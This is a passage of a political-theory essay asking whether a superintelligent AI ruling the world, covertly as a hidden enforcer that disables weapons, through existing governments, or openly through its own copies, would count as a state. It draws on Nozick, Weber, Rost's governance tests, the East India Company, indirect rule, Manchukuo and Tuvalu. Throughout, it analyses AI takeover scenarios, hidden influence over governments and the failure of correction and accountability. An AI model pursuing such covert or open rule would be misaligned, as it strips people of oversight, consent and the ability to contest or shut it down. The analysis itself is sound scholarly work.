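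By this principle, whether the enforcer may stop a rival depends on what the rival would do on its own. An AI that waits for its owner's orders is like a new weapon in an arsenal, and the enforcer may not forbid it merely because the owner might misuse it. An AI that will try to seize power once switched on is more like the device with the countdown. The enforcer would have to tell the two apart with its own supremacy at stake.

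### Believing in an unseen power

A perfectly hidden enforcer fails Weber's test of legitimacy because nobody can believe in it, but complete secrecy would be hard to maintain. If missiles failed to launch in several invasions, people would suspect that something was stopping them, and they might be thankful for it. People can be grateful to a benefactor they cannot identify, as a village may be to whoever clears the snow at night.

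However, the villagers can be grateful for the cleared path without believing that the stranger has a right to rule them. Nozick pointed out in a footnote that it is hard to define legitimacy by people's attitudes without circularity, because the relevant attitude is the belief that the government rules legitimately. He also observed that citizens who think they have a duty to obey a state will pay its taxes and fight its battles more or less willingly, while the victims of an openly aggressive agency will not. The background enforcer needs no taxes or recruits and issues no orders, so even people who guessed that it existed would have little occasion to ask whether they ought to obey it. Wendt, who denies that gangs and despotic empires are states, would presumably exclude it as well.

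When an AI rules through existing governments, people regard those governments, rather than the AI, as legitimate. A French baker, for example, thinks that French law binds her because her representatives passed it. Her belief makes the French Republic legitimate in Weber's sense, and the AI benefits from her obedience. If she discovered that the AI was making the decisions, she might transfer her loyalty to it, or she might come to regard neither it nor the Republic as legitimate.

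A superintelligence that ruled openly could persuade people that it had a right to rule, perhaps too easily, since it would by definition have better social skills than any politician. If nearly everyone came to believe this, its rule would be legitimate in the sociological sense, however it had persuaded them. Their belief would be little evidence of whether its rule was morally rightful.

On Nozick's account, the dominant agency may use the powers its clients have given it, but it has no right to be dominant. In the same way, a restaurant may serve and bill you if you choose to eat there, but it has no right to your custom. The dominant agency has a stronger claim to act than a small agency because more people have authorised it. Nobody has authorised the background enforcer, so it has only the right Nozick gives everyone, to help an unwilling victim whose rights are under threat. That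 right might justify stopping an invasion, but it is a weak basis for permanently controlling the world's weapons.

### Rost's six tests

Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives a fuller answer in the moral sense. It is one of the few sources to apply political theory directly to rule by a superintelligence. Rost deliberately chose a mild case. The AI has a limited task, such as checking that countries comply with treaties, and is not a world government. National and local governments keep all their other powers. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and the arrangement lapses unless they renew it. Rost also assumed that the AI at least tries to do its job.

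Rost evaluated this arrangement on six dimensions and classified its failures by what it would take to repair them.

| Dimension | Question | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can the governed assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | Fails at present, but technical progress might help |
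| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | Can the governed effectively contest what it does? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Institutional resilience | Can government carry on if it fails? | Structural failure that better design might fix |

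Rost calls a failure structural if it persists however people build the system and grows worse as the gap in ability widens. Two of the four seem open to familiar remedies. Several AIs that checked one another might avoid the single point of failure that one AI at the top creates. Independent courts might keep the AI to its task, although Rost expects constant pressure to expand that task. Legislatures would hand over more work because the AI did it well, crises would seem to require the AI to exceed its powers, and the boundaries of its task would be vague. The background enforcer would face the problem of vague boundaries at once, because it would have to decide, for instance, whether a naval blockade or an attack on a power grid counted as war.

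The legitimacy failure is harder to repair. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if its holders can justify it with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Citizens cannot accept or reject reasons that they cannot understand. Rost distinguishes *opacity*, where people lack the tools to see how an AI reached its decision, from *incomprehensibility*, where they could see every step and still not follow it. A diligent reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion because the judge has the same kind of mind. Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be incomprehensible, since its advantage comes from thinking in ways that people cannot. Rost grants that better tools might solve the problem if it turned out to be only opacity.

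The other failure that needs new theory concerns domination. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of anyone with the uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in a person's life, whether or not they use it. By this definition, a slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree. Likewise, the baker in Lyon would be less free under the background enforcer even if it never interfered with anything she did. The usual remedy for a dominating institution is reform, such as replacing its officials or narrowing its powers. But Rost argues that reform would not end the AI's domination if it comes from the AI being so much more capable than people.

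Rost also found that safeguards that normally work separately would fail together. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor and choose a different one next time. All of these checks depend on overseers being able to judge the bank's performance, so if they cannot judge an AI's performance, they lose all of the checks at once.

One objection is that Rost took the tests from democratic theory and then found that a non-democratic ruler fails them. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely pass on accountability, for example, while software that scores defendants for sentencing partly fails on legitimacy. This shows that the tests can distinguish between institutions, but it gives somebody who rejects democratic standards no reason to accept them. Anyone who does accept them can reasonably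 infer that the three arrangements tested here would do worse overall than Rost's case, because none of them guarantees people a way to dissolve the AI's role or a regular vote on renewing it.

### Judging the record instead of the reasons

A defender of AI rule can reply that people do not need to understand a ruler's reasoning. On the philosopher Joseph Raz's *service conception*, an authority is legitimate if people who follow its directives do better at acting on the reasons they already have. A patient with good reason to want to recover will probably do so more reliably by taking the dose her doctor prescribes than by working one out herself. She does not need to know any pharmacology, only to have evidence that the doctor's patients tend to get well. People could judge an AI in the same way, by whether wars had stopped.

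Rost considers this the most promising path to legitimacy but sees two obstacles. An AI that changes the world on a large scale makes it hard to know what would have happened without it. It could also predict how people would measure its success, and could influence the measurements. If people judged it by deaths in war, it might keep those low while doing harm that people weren't measuring.

These obstacles seem most serious for an open ruler that manages everything. The background enforcer's record would be easier to assess, since historians could compare the number of wars before and after it appeared without understanding how it worked. Rost suggests limiting an AI to areas where people can assess the results, and war looks like one of them. But Raz's account concerns directives that people follow, and a hidden enforcer issues none. To use this defence, it would have to reveal itself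 and tell people what it forbids, which would also make it more like a state. Raz's account also leaves Pettit's objection unanswered, because people might be unable to stop even a ruler with an excellent record if it changed course.

### A law against a weapon, and a world without it

The background enforcer would make some violence impossible instead of forbidding and punishing it. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls this *technological management* and contrasts it with regulation by rules. *Law, Technology, and Our Governance Dilemma* raises the possibility of managing places, products and processes so that governance relies less on humans and rules.

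The philosopher Bibi van den Berg compared a speed limit sign with a speed bump in an interview with the journalist Bart Braun (*Resistance is futile*, 2016). A driver who sees the sign decides whether to slow down, but a speed bump damages the car of anyone who doesn't. The speed bump is an intermediate case, because a driver who doesn't mind wrecking the car can still race over it. A car that could not exceed the limit on that street would leave the driver no choice.

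If a law bans private missiles, an engineer who wants to build a guided missile can read the law and ask a lawyer whether it covers her weather rocket. She can obey the law, campaign against it or break it. If she breaks it and the police find out, they arrest her, and a court hears her side. The judge may decide that the rocket is not a missile, or the jury may refuse to convict.

Under technological management, the guidance unit never works. The factory's machines turn out faulty parts, and the control software crashes whenever the engineer runs it. Nobody arrests or tries her, because she has committed no crime. If the AI has mistaken a weather rocket for a missile, she has no court to appeal to. If the AI is hidden, she may conclude that she is a bad engineer.

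In *Technological management and the rule of law*, Brownsword (2016) asked whether the rule of law and the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's principles of legality could apply to an environment of this kind. Fuller thought, among other things, that laws should be public and clear, and that officials should follow them. The hidden enforcer would completely violate the requirement that laws be public. It could apply its ban with perfect consistency, but the engineer would have no published rule to check its conduct against.

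Prevention also affects people who would never have done any harm. The enforcer would restrict every engineer on Earth, whereas a court punishes only those it finds guilty. Nozick used the term *preventive restraint* for all such restrictions, from gun control to locking people up because they seem likely to commit crimes. He couldn't reject the idea altogether, since the ban on private justice is preventive too, but he insisted on compensation. He imagined housing people in preventive detention in a fenced area with resort hotels, pleasant enough to make up for what they had lost. An engineer who can't build missiles would need much less compensation, and most people would need none.

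Whether the AI uses force on the engineer depends on how it stops her. If it owns the factory and declines to make the part, it is only refusing to do business with her. If it sabotages her machines, it is using force against her property, though it never touches her. If she builds the part by hand and a robot takes it from her, that is clearly physical force. To make the missile impossible to build, and not just difficult, the AI would need to be ready to do all three, because some people would get around the milder measures.

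The enforcer would therefore have force in reserve, and Weber too regarded force as a last resort. But in his definition the staff use force to uphold the association's rules, and the engineer has not broken any rule, because nobody has made one. The AI could make a rule by publishing its ban. Her missile would still fail, but she would know why and could argue against the ban.

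## The East India Company: an administration and an army without a state of its own

Unlike the protection agency that becomes a state in Nozick's thought experiment, the English East India Company was real. It was founded in London in 1600 as a trading company and came to govern tens of millions of people, with its own courts, tax collectors and army. Politicians at the time argued about whether it was a state, and historians still do. If it was not, then an AI might also run a whole country's administration without being a state.

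### From a royal charter to a tax office

The English Crown lent the Company its first powers. Its founding charter allowed it to make laws and punish offenders, as long as the laws did not conflict with England's. From 1661 it could raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian rulers, and from 1677 it could mint money. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) traces the growth of these powers through the records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795.

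In India the Company also needed the permission of the Mughal emperors, and it learned to play one superior off against the other. The directors told their agents to obtain Mughal grants in the name of the Company rather than the English nation, so that the English government could not claim authority over what the grants covered.

The Company became a territorial power in Bengal. In 1756 the nawab, who ruled the province under the Mughals, attacked the Company's fort at Calcutta. Robert Clive recaptured the city for the Company in January 1757 and won the Battle of Plassey that June. In 1765 the Company obtained the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes, from the Mughal emperor. It had been buying Indian cloth largely with silver shipped from Europe, and could now buy it with taxes collected in Bengal, including from the weavers.

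Srivastava puts the number of Bengalis the Company began to tax at 10 million, twice the population of England. Clive, however, told Parliament in 1769 that the Company had twenty million subjects, between five and six million pounds a year in revenue, and an army of fifty thousand men. By 1800 its army was bigger than England's. Warren Hastings, its governor-general, had by then set up a revenue board and two courts. The senior civil service had fewer than a thousand British officials even in the 1850s, and depended on a far larger number of Indian clerks, policemen and revenue officers.

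### Company-state or delegate?

The historian Philip Stern argued in *The Company-State* (2011) that the Company was a political body and a corporate sovereign long before it conquered Bengal. In the seventeenth century it was already collecting taxes, looking after public health, founding colonies and making war. Reviews in History describes the book as challenging the old idea that the Company became an imperial power hesitantly and almost unknowingly. The directors' letters support Stern. In 1689 they told their council in Bombay that revenue must "make us a nation" in India, and that without it they were only a large number of interlopers (unlicensed traders) with a royal charter.

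A lawsuit from the same decade gives some support to both sides. The Company sued Thomas Sandys, who had planned a trading voyage to the East without its licence. Sandys's side objected that the Company's powers made it "a sort of republic for the management of trade". The Company won, but the court based its decision on the King's sole power over trade, war and peace, which made the Company his delegate. The court also cited the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius and added that nearly a century's possession of the trade would in time give the Company a right to it.

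Srivastava argues that the Company's view of itself changed after it took Bengal. In 1698 the directors had defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances" against a rival company. When Parliament proposed to regulate the Company in the 1770s, they spoke only of rights. Hastings went further, maintaining that the Company's sovereignty over Benares rested on Mughal law and custom and that no Act of Parliament had created it. Srivastava attributes this change largely to war, because each peace negotiation forced the Company to state what it claimed to own and by what right.

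Parliament never accepted the claim. In 1767 the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year to keep Bengal's revenues, but within three years it was in financial crisis and could not pay. It needed a bailout, and in 1773 Parliament resolved that its civil and military powers "of right belong to the State". The India Act of 1784 placed six government commissioners over its Indian affairs and forbade it to pursue schemes of conquest, although the Company went on starting wars. Edmund Burke, who had once defended the Company's charter, led the impeachment of Warren Hastings, whom the Lords acquitted after a trial that ran from 1788 to 1795. Burke called the Company "a state in the disguise of a merchant", but held that it was a subordinate one, because no government ever delegates absolute power. An Act of 1813 declared the Crown's "undoubted sovereignty" over the Company's territories.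 Another in 1833 ended its trade and left it only the work of governing, which Parliament took away in 1858.

The way it ended seems to me the best evidence that the Company's authority was delegated, since nobody had to defeat it in battle.

When Parliament passed an Act to take over the Company's territories in India, the directors handed them over. To refuse, they would have had to defy Parliament, and they and their shareholders lived in England under its laws. The Company's abolition alone would prove little about whether it was a state, because conquered states also come to an end. But conquerors do not usually abolish a state by a vote that its own leaders obey.

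The dispute in London made little difference to a weaver in Bengal in 1780. The Company had central institutions, a territory and the power to make binding rules there, which is most of what Mann requires of a state. Distance helped it, because an exchange of letters between London and Calcutta took about ten months, long enough for a war to begin and end. Officials in India therefore made the decisions, and their superiors in London heard about them later. A board in charge of an AGI project could end up in the same position as those superiors if its AI acted much faster than the members could read its reports. Parliament eventually recovered the powers it had lent the Company, but whether such a board could recover its own would depend on who or what carried out its orders.

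### What a ruler needs from its staff

The administrative test of statehood is whether a ruler has a standing staff that carries out its orders across a territory. The Company passed easily without being a state, so passing cannot be enough to make an organisation one. An administration can also change owners easily. After the Crown took over from the Company in 1858, many of the same officials went on collecting the same taxes from the same villages. Weber thought this was typical of bureaucracies, and observed that an enemy who occupies a country can keep its officials at work and need only replace the people at the top.

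In Weber's account, a bureaucracy is a hierarchy of offices, each with a defined area of responsibility, that works by general rules and keeps written files. Officials are appointed for their training, work full time for a salary and can hope for promotion. They do not own their posts or their equipment, so a tax collector cannot sell his job or keep the taxes he collects. They are free outside their duties and can resign. The early Company fell well short of this, since its employees traded for their own profit and some came home very rich. The Company came closer from the late 1780s, when Lord Cornwallis, then governor-general, raised salaries and barred revenue officials from private trade.

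Weber thought that such a staff makes a ruler both powerful and dependent on it. He cannot do the work of thousands of specialists and usually knows less about it than they do. A good official, in Weber's view, protests against an order he thinks is mistaken but, if his superior insists, carries it out as though he agreed with it. The ruler relies on that willingness. Weber also noticed that a ruler with a loyal enough staff can stop caring whether the population thinks his power is rightful, but he still has to give the staff some reason to obey, such as belief, habit or a share of the proceeds.

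In 1857 the Company lost the obedience of much of its staff. Its Bengal Army had roughly 130,000 Indian soldiers, many of them from Awadh, a kingdom the Company had annexed the year before. A rumour spread that the cartridges for a new rifle, which soldiers tore open with their teeth, were greased with the fat of cows and pigs, an outrage to both Hindus and Muslims. At Meerut, 85 cavalrymen refused to take the cartridges, and a court martial sent them to prison in irons. On 10 May their comrades freed them, killed British officers and civilians, and set off for Delhi, where they proclaimed the Mughal emperor their ruler. Most of the Bengal Army then mutinied, or its officers disarmed it before it could. Across much of northern India the Company's courts and tax offices stopped working.

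The Company's armies in Madras and Bombay mostly stayed loyal, and British commanders brutally put down the rebellion with regiments from overseas and recruits from the Punjab. The sepoys' refusal did not free India, but it ended the Company's rule, because Parliament blamed the Company for the disaster. When the Crown took over, the Company's European soldiers objected that nobody had asked them whether they wished to change masters, and about 10,000 took their discharge and went home.

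### Officials that are copies of the ruler

Machines are already doing some official work. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that AI agents can draft legislation and write opinions like a judge's, and suggests that they could soon look for fraud in government payments. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes one risk, which is that an agent raises a debt against somebody, refuses a benefit or cancels a licence on grounds that the statute does not support, and nobody can identify an officer who made the decision. Agents make too many of these decisions, too quickly, for an official to review each one. Weber's bureaucracy, by contrast, has a named person in every office whom a citizen can argue with and a superior can discipline.

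An AI that ruled openly might fill every office with copies of itself. One copy would hear the baker's quarrel with her supplier, another would inspect her kitchen, and a third would operate the machine that seized her oven. The copies would have files, rules, training and areas of responsibility, but no salaries, careers or private lives. None of the works discussed here settles whether they would be a staff in Weber's sense, so the answer has to be inferred from what he thought a staff was for.

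If every copy would do exactly what the ruler would do in its place, the ruler has no need to give orders. It would have no staff, like Weber's chief without followers. But copies with separate memories might come to different judgments. A copy that had spent ten years hearing disputes between bakers in Lyon might think a new flour tax foolish for reasons the centre had never come across. An instruction to enforce the tax would then be a real command, which the copy might disobey. If the centre found it necessary to audit its copies, that would be a practical sign that it had a staff.

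Even so, copies of an AI would probably refuse orders differently from people. British rule survived 1857 partly because the Company had three armies, recruited in different regions from people with different grievances, and only one of them collapsed in the mutiny. Copies with the same training would tend to object to the same orders for the same reasons. The AI would then face either no mutiny or a nearly universal one, and if every copy rejected an order, the AI would more or less have changed its mind.

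Several recent works discuss what people would lose if soldiers and police could not refuse orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that a government cannot antagonise its security forces too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because the forces could overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else did. Automating those forces weakens this check. It also makes protest less effective, because a government with good enough AI might predict unrest and stop it early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility of a dictator with drones and robots built for total loyalty. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Carvalho argues that rulers have had a reason to provide such things as public schools because they needed large populations to fight and work for them, and that capable enough machines would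 remove this need. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic.

These arguments are mostly about people who rule with the help of machines. When the AI is itself the ruler, the risk of someone else taking control of its robot army may matter less. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists ways to capture an automated force, including hidden backdoors, instructions slipped in by insiders, and cyberattack. Troops that cannot refuse orders would also obey an impostor who has their commander's codes. A human dictator would have to trust engineers to prevent this, whereas a superintelligence could presumably guard its own machines.

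Some people want AI systems to be built to refuse certain orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when breaking it would benefit the people they work for. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic describes the values it intends for its model Claude, says Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage from it that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It is less clear that weapons can work this way. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons can permit disobedience, and suggests that countries might do well to insist that even their enemies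 keep humans in control.

AIs built to refuse illegal or illegitimate orders could restrain a president who commanded an army of them. Such refusal would do much less to restrain an AI that ruled openly through its own copies. A ruler that can change the law can make its orders legal before giving them, and the copies would judge legitimacy by the ruler's own standards. Refusal would be a real check only if the officials had values that the ruler had not given them, as the sepoys had religious beliefs that the Company had neither taught them nor understood.

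A background enforcer hardly has an administration. It needs sensors and some means of disabling missiles, but it needs no clerks and doesn't deal with the public. An AI that rules through existing governments, by contrast, has an administration of millions of human officials, all of whom believe they work for someone else.

### Princes who took advice

The Company also ruled this way in a large part of India, which it left under hereditary princes. Historians call this indirect rule. Typically the prince kept his throne, his courts and his taxes, but gave up his own foreign policy, paid for a force of Company troops, and accepted a British adviser, called a Resident, at his capital. In a treaty of 1801, the ruler of Awadh promised always to consult the Company's officers and follow their advice. His successors kept the throne until 1856, when the Company decided that they were governing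 badly and annexed the kingdom.

The Crown took over the system in 1858 and kept it. When India became independent in 1947, more than 500 princely states still held about two-fifths of the subcontinent's land. The richest of the princes, the Nizam of Hyderabad, tried to negotiate with the British government as an equal. In 1926 the viceroy, Lord Reading, replied that the Crown was supreme in India and that no Indian ruler could justifiably claim to negotiate on equal terms.

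Indirect rule was cheap, and subjects went on obeying a ruler they already knew. An AI might choose to rule through existing governments for the same reasons, but its power would be harder to see. Everyone at court knew who the Resident was, and a treaty set out what the prince owed. The Resident also relied on the court for much of his information, which gave a clever prince some freedom to act. A prime minister would have much less freedom with an AI adviser that had read every file in the ministry.

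Taking advice does not by itself make a government subordinate. If a finance minister accepts every forecast from her economists but could reject one and keep her job, she is still in charge and they only have influence. The ruler of Awadh was in a different position, because the Company had troops in his country. Like the minister, governments that always followed an AI's advice because it was good would not yet be under its rule, though it might be impossible to know this until one of them rejected the advice.

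### Independence in law and in fact

To decide whether a state is subordinate, international lawyers still use a definition of independence that the Italian judge Dionisio Anzilotti gave in 1931. Germany and Austria had planned a customs union, and the Council of the League of Nations asked the Permanent Court of International Justice whether the plan was compatible with Austria's promise, made after the First World War, not to give up its independence. The judges advised by eight votes to seven that it was not. Anzilotti agreed with the majority but gave his own reasons, which included the definition.

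Anzilotti held that a state is independent if no authority is above it except international law. Treaties can restrict it severely without ending its independence, so long as they do not put it under the legal authority of another state. He also did not count practical dependence on other countries as a loss of independence. A small country that sells everything it produces to one large neighbour may have very little choice about its policies, but it is still independent in law.

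By this test, an AI that secretly directed the French government would leave France independent, because no treaty or statute would give the AI authority over France. Anzilotti also described dependence as a relation between two states, one of which can legally impose its will on the other, and the AI may not be a state. The Indian princes were less independent by this test, since they had agreed in writing to be subordinate, although they probably had more real freedom than ministers who did whatever an AI decided. Brownlie's view that a state must be independent therefore casts less doubt on France's statehood than it first seemed to, at least if independence means what Anzilotti meant by it.

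Lawyers have sometimes looked beyond a state's formal independence to who actually governs it. A few days after the court gave its opinion, Japanese troops began to seize Manchuria, in north-eastern China. In March 1932 a new state called Manchukuo was declared there, headed by Puyi, the last emperor of China. It had a flag, a cabinet and a declaration of independence. A League commission under the British peer Lord Lytton investigated and found that the premier and ministers were Chinese, but that Japanese officials held the most powerful posts and the state could not have come into being without Japanese troops. The League's members refused to recognise Manchukuo, and Japan left the League. The legal scholar James Crawford, in *The Creation of States in International Law*, later distinguished formal independence from actual independence, which requires a state's own authorities to hold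 some minimum of real governing power. Manchukuo was independent only in the formal sense.

France under the AI would also seem to lack actual independence. But Manchukuo was a new state created by an invasion, whereas there is a strong presumption under international law that an established state continues to exist. Norway is a closer comparison. It remained a state while Vidkun Quisling governed it on behalf of the German occupiers, and the Allies dealt with its lawful government in London. Lawyers could say that Norway had a puppet government but had not become a puppet state. The same description would fit France, although the puppets would be elected ministers and there would be no government in exile to recognise.

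Proof would also be difficult. Lytton's commission could count the Japanese officials in each ministry, but an investigator in Paris would find French ministers and civil servants, and perhaps evidence that the government subscribed to an AI service.

### Two international administrations

An organisation can also govern a territory with full legal authority and not be a state. In August 1999 the people of East Timor voted for independence from Indonesia, and militias backed by the Indonesian army destroyed much of the country. That October the UN Security Council set up a transitional administration with all legislative and executive power, including the administration of justice. One UN official, Sérgio Vieira de Mello, could make laws by signing them. The mission could deploy nearly 9,000 troops and more than 1,600 police. Timorese critics complained that their people had little say, and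 the mission gradually brought Timorese into the government. On 20 May 2002 it handed power to the new state. For two and a half years the UN did nearly everything a state does, but it held the territory for the Timorese and had promised to leave. An AI could in principle receive the same kind of mandate and would then be a government without being a state, though whether it left on time would depend on the AI as well as on the mandate.

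The Board of Peace for Gaza has a mandate but has so far done very little governing. UN Security Council *Resolution 2803*, adopted in November 2025, makes the Board a transitional administration that oversees Gaza until a reformed Palestinian Authority can take over, and authorises it until the end of 2027. A committee of Palestinian technocrats is supposed to run daily services, and an International Stabilization Force to provide security. ASIL's *The Security Council as Architect* questions whether the Council may rearrange the government of an occupied territory without the consent of its residents.

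The Board's charter (Magid, *Full text*) creates a permanent body to deal with conflicts anywhere and does not mention Gaza. Ayesha Naz points out in JURIST's *A Veto You Can’t See* (2026) that it names Donald Trump personally as chairman, with no fixed term. He chooses his successor, must approve the Board's decisions, and has the final word on what the charter means. Naz argues that the Council has lent its authority to a body it cannot oversee. Wisdorff reports in *The Board of Peace* (2026) that the US government announced in June that it would turn the Board into a nongovernmental organisation, which critics saw as a way to avoid oversight by Congress. If that happens, a private body will hold the powers of a government by international mandate, much as the Company held its powers by charter.

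The Company, however, had tax collectors and soldiers in Bengal. By July 2026 donors had pledged about $17 billion to the Board but paid very little of it, and the Palestinian committee was stuck in Egypt. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that Hamas had accepted a plan in July to disarm and give up governing Gaza, but at the end of November the American ambassador to the UN and the Board's chief, Nickolay Mladenov, were still calling on it to hand over its weapons. AsiaOne's *Board of Peace officials brief Trump and UN on Gaza developments* (2026) reported that they were also still urging Israel to let the committee in. On 29 November Israel approved a first small deployment of the stabilisation force, solely to disarm Hamas. The Board's officials had once envisaged a force of 20,000. Cornwell's *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says*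 (2026) reported that on 3 December the force's commander said up to 500 personnel would enter Rafah, a largely destroyed city under Israeli military control, within 60 days.

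## Tuvalu: whether a state needs territory and a population

The UN governed East Timor for two and a half years without being a state, whereas Tuvalu may one day be a state with nothing left to govern. About 10,000 people live there, on nine Pacific atolls that total 26 square kilometres and rise to only about 4.5 metres above the sea. TRT World's *Australia, Tuvalu sign treaty to counter climate crisis, bolster security* reported an estimate that by 2050 the tides will flood half of the capital, Funafuti, every day.

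The Montevideo criteria for statehood include a permanent population and a defined territory. If Tuvalu lost both and ceased to be a state, its people could lose their nationality and its government its seat at the UN. Losing its land could also end Tuvalu's control over fishing, which a coastal state has for up to 200 nautical miles from its shores. Tuvalu depends almost entirely on income from fishing licences and from internet addresses ending in .tv. The stakes are even clearer in neighbouring Kiribati, which has 3.5 million square kilometres of ocean and whose land makes up just 0.02% of its territory (Anderson, 2026, *World Leaders Approve First UN Declaration On Sea Level Rise*).

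An AI raises doubts about the territory and population criteria for the opposite reason. It could control the whole Earth without having any territory of its own, and billions of people could obey it without being its population.

### What Tuvalu has done

Tuvalu amended its constitution in 2023 to declare that the state "shall remain in perpetuity" whatever land it loses to climate change or other causes (Constitute Project, *Tuvalu 2023*, 2023). The new text also defines the country's area by coordinates, so that its borders stay fixed as the coastline recedes.

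A constitution cannot oblige other countries to agree, so Tuvalu has also looked for allies. In Article 2 of a treaty signed in November 2023, Australia and Tuvalu recognise that Tuvalu's statehood and sovereignty will continue despite rising seas (DFAT, *Treaty text Falepili Union*). Australia also agreed to let Tuvaluans live, study and work there, and offers up to 280 of them a visa each year. Applicants in the first visa ballot, in 2025, and their families made up more than four-fifths of Tuvalu's population. The treaty that protects Tuvalu's statehood therefore also makes it easier for its people to leave. The Lowy Institute's *Australia and Tuvalu's Falepili Union was only half the answer* points out that there is no precedent for how Australia would honour its recognition of a country without land.

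Tuvalu's third project is a digital copy of itself. In 2022 Simon Kofe, then its foreign minister, announced that the country would recreate its islands online, and surveyors have since scanned them in three dimensions. The government also wants to keep its records and run its services online. A server can store registers of land and voters, but it can't give people a place to live. The prime minister, Feleti Teo, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that digital technology was helping to preserve Tuvalu's sovereignty and institutions. Global Issues' *Tuvalu urges decisive global action as rising seas threaten its future* (2026) reports that he also said Tuvalu had reclaimed 15.3 hectares of land from the sea and was working on another 10.

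### A presumption without a stated reason

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an authoritative but non-binding advisory opinion on climate change. Some governments had asked the Court to presume that a state continues even if it loses all its territory and its people have to leave. The Court held only that an established state does not necessarily stop being one when it loses one of the elements that make it up. An article on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog complained that the Court gave no reasoning for this view. The Court also did not name the elements, though it presumably meant something like the Montevideo list. It referred to the loss of *one* element, whereas Tuvalu could lose both its land and its resident population.

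The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had finished its own work on the subject two months earlier. Its *Final report of the Study Group on sea-level rise* (2025) observes that the Montevideo criteria serve to identify a state and do not address whether it continues to exist when the sea rises. The Commission based continuity on states' right to preserve their existence and territorial integrity, and on peoples' right to self-determination, meaning their right to choose their own political status. It concluded that nobody may deprive a population of its state's continuity without that population's consent. The Alliance of Small Island States had gone further, declaring that its members' statehood will end only if their own people explicitly seek and freely choose something else (AOSIS 2024).

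In May 2026 the General Assembly voted 141 to 8 for a resolution that welcomed the Court's opinion and affirmed the "continuity of statehood". The legal research centre ICLRC considers this more definite than anything the Court had said. In September a meeting of world leaders approved the first UN declaration on sea-level rise, which the General Assembly endorsed without a vote on 12 October. The declaration affirms a presumption in favour of continued statehood, including UN membership, but is not binding.

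The presumption that Tuvalu is still a state puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to remove it from the UN. But in *The UN Declaration on Sea Level Rise* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Matthias Nouvet points out that the declaration gives no ground for the presumption. *Concluding the Normative Synergy on State Continuity*, also in EJIL: Talk!, had made a similar point about governments' earlier statements, which showed broad agreement that island states should survive but not on the legal means. This matters little to Tuvalu as long as everyone wants it to survive, but without a stated ground it is harder to tell what else the presumption covers.

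### The pope and the knights

The Holy See, the pope's office and government, had no territory for 59 years. Italian troops took Rome, the last of the Papal States, in September 1870, and Pius IX withdrew into the Vatican and refused to accept the loss. Foreign governments kept exchanging envoys with the popes and making agreements with them, and in 1885 Leo XIII mediated a dispute between Germany and Spain over the Caroline Islands. In 1929 Italy signed the Lateran Treaty with the Holy See and accepted its sovereignty over 44 hectares of Rome, now Vatican City. The Holy See must therefore have been able to make treaties before it regained territory.

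The Papal States ceased to exist when they lost their territory. The Holy See kept its legal personality, the capacity to have rights and duties under international law, but the UN has this too without being a state, so the case does not show that a state can outlive its territory. The popes did not think legal personality was enough. They wanted some land, however little, so that no government could treat them as its subjects.

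The Sovereign Order of Malta began as a hospital in medieval Jerusalem, ruled Rhodes and then Malta, and lost Malta to Napoleon in 1798. In 1802 Britain and France agreed to return the island to the Order, but Britain kept it and the Order never got its land back. The Order now runs hospitals and ambulances from a palace in Rome. It issues passports and stamps, exchanges ambassadors with more than 100 states and has observer status at the UN. But it does not claim to be a state, and its roughly 13,000 members are citizens of other countries. Its independence is also limited. Pope Francis obtained the resignation of its Grand Master in 2017 and gave it a new constitution in 2022.

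Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are better precedents for Tuvalu. The Soviet Union annexed all three in 1940, but the United States and many other governments never legally recognized the annexation, and some Baltic diplomats kept their legations open for half a century. In 1991 the three countries resumed their independence as the same states, not as new ones. The comparison is limited, though, because their land and most of their people were still there.

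Would-be states are treated less generously than existing ones. In 1967 a former British army major, Roy Bates, occupied a disused gun platform off the Suffolk coast and declared it the Principality of Sealand. A German who had acquired Sealand's nationality later asked a court in Cologne to declare that he was no longer German. The court refused in 1978, holding that a state's territory must be a natural part of the Earth's surface and that its people must share a permanent communal life. Sealand met neither requirement. When dozens of governments recognised Palestine in 1988, its exiled leaders controlled none of the land, but they claimed particular land and Palestinians lived on it.

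So a state need not end when it loses its territory, but hardly anything has become a state without having or at least claiming some. Tuvalu benefits from this leniency toward existing states, but a governing AI would have to meet the stricter standard for new ones.

### Machines, obedience and claims

None of these sources discusses an AI, so we have to infer how they apply to one. An AI's "territory" could mean the land where its machines are, the area where people obey its orders, or the land it claims.

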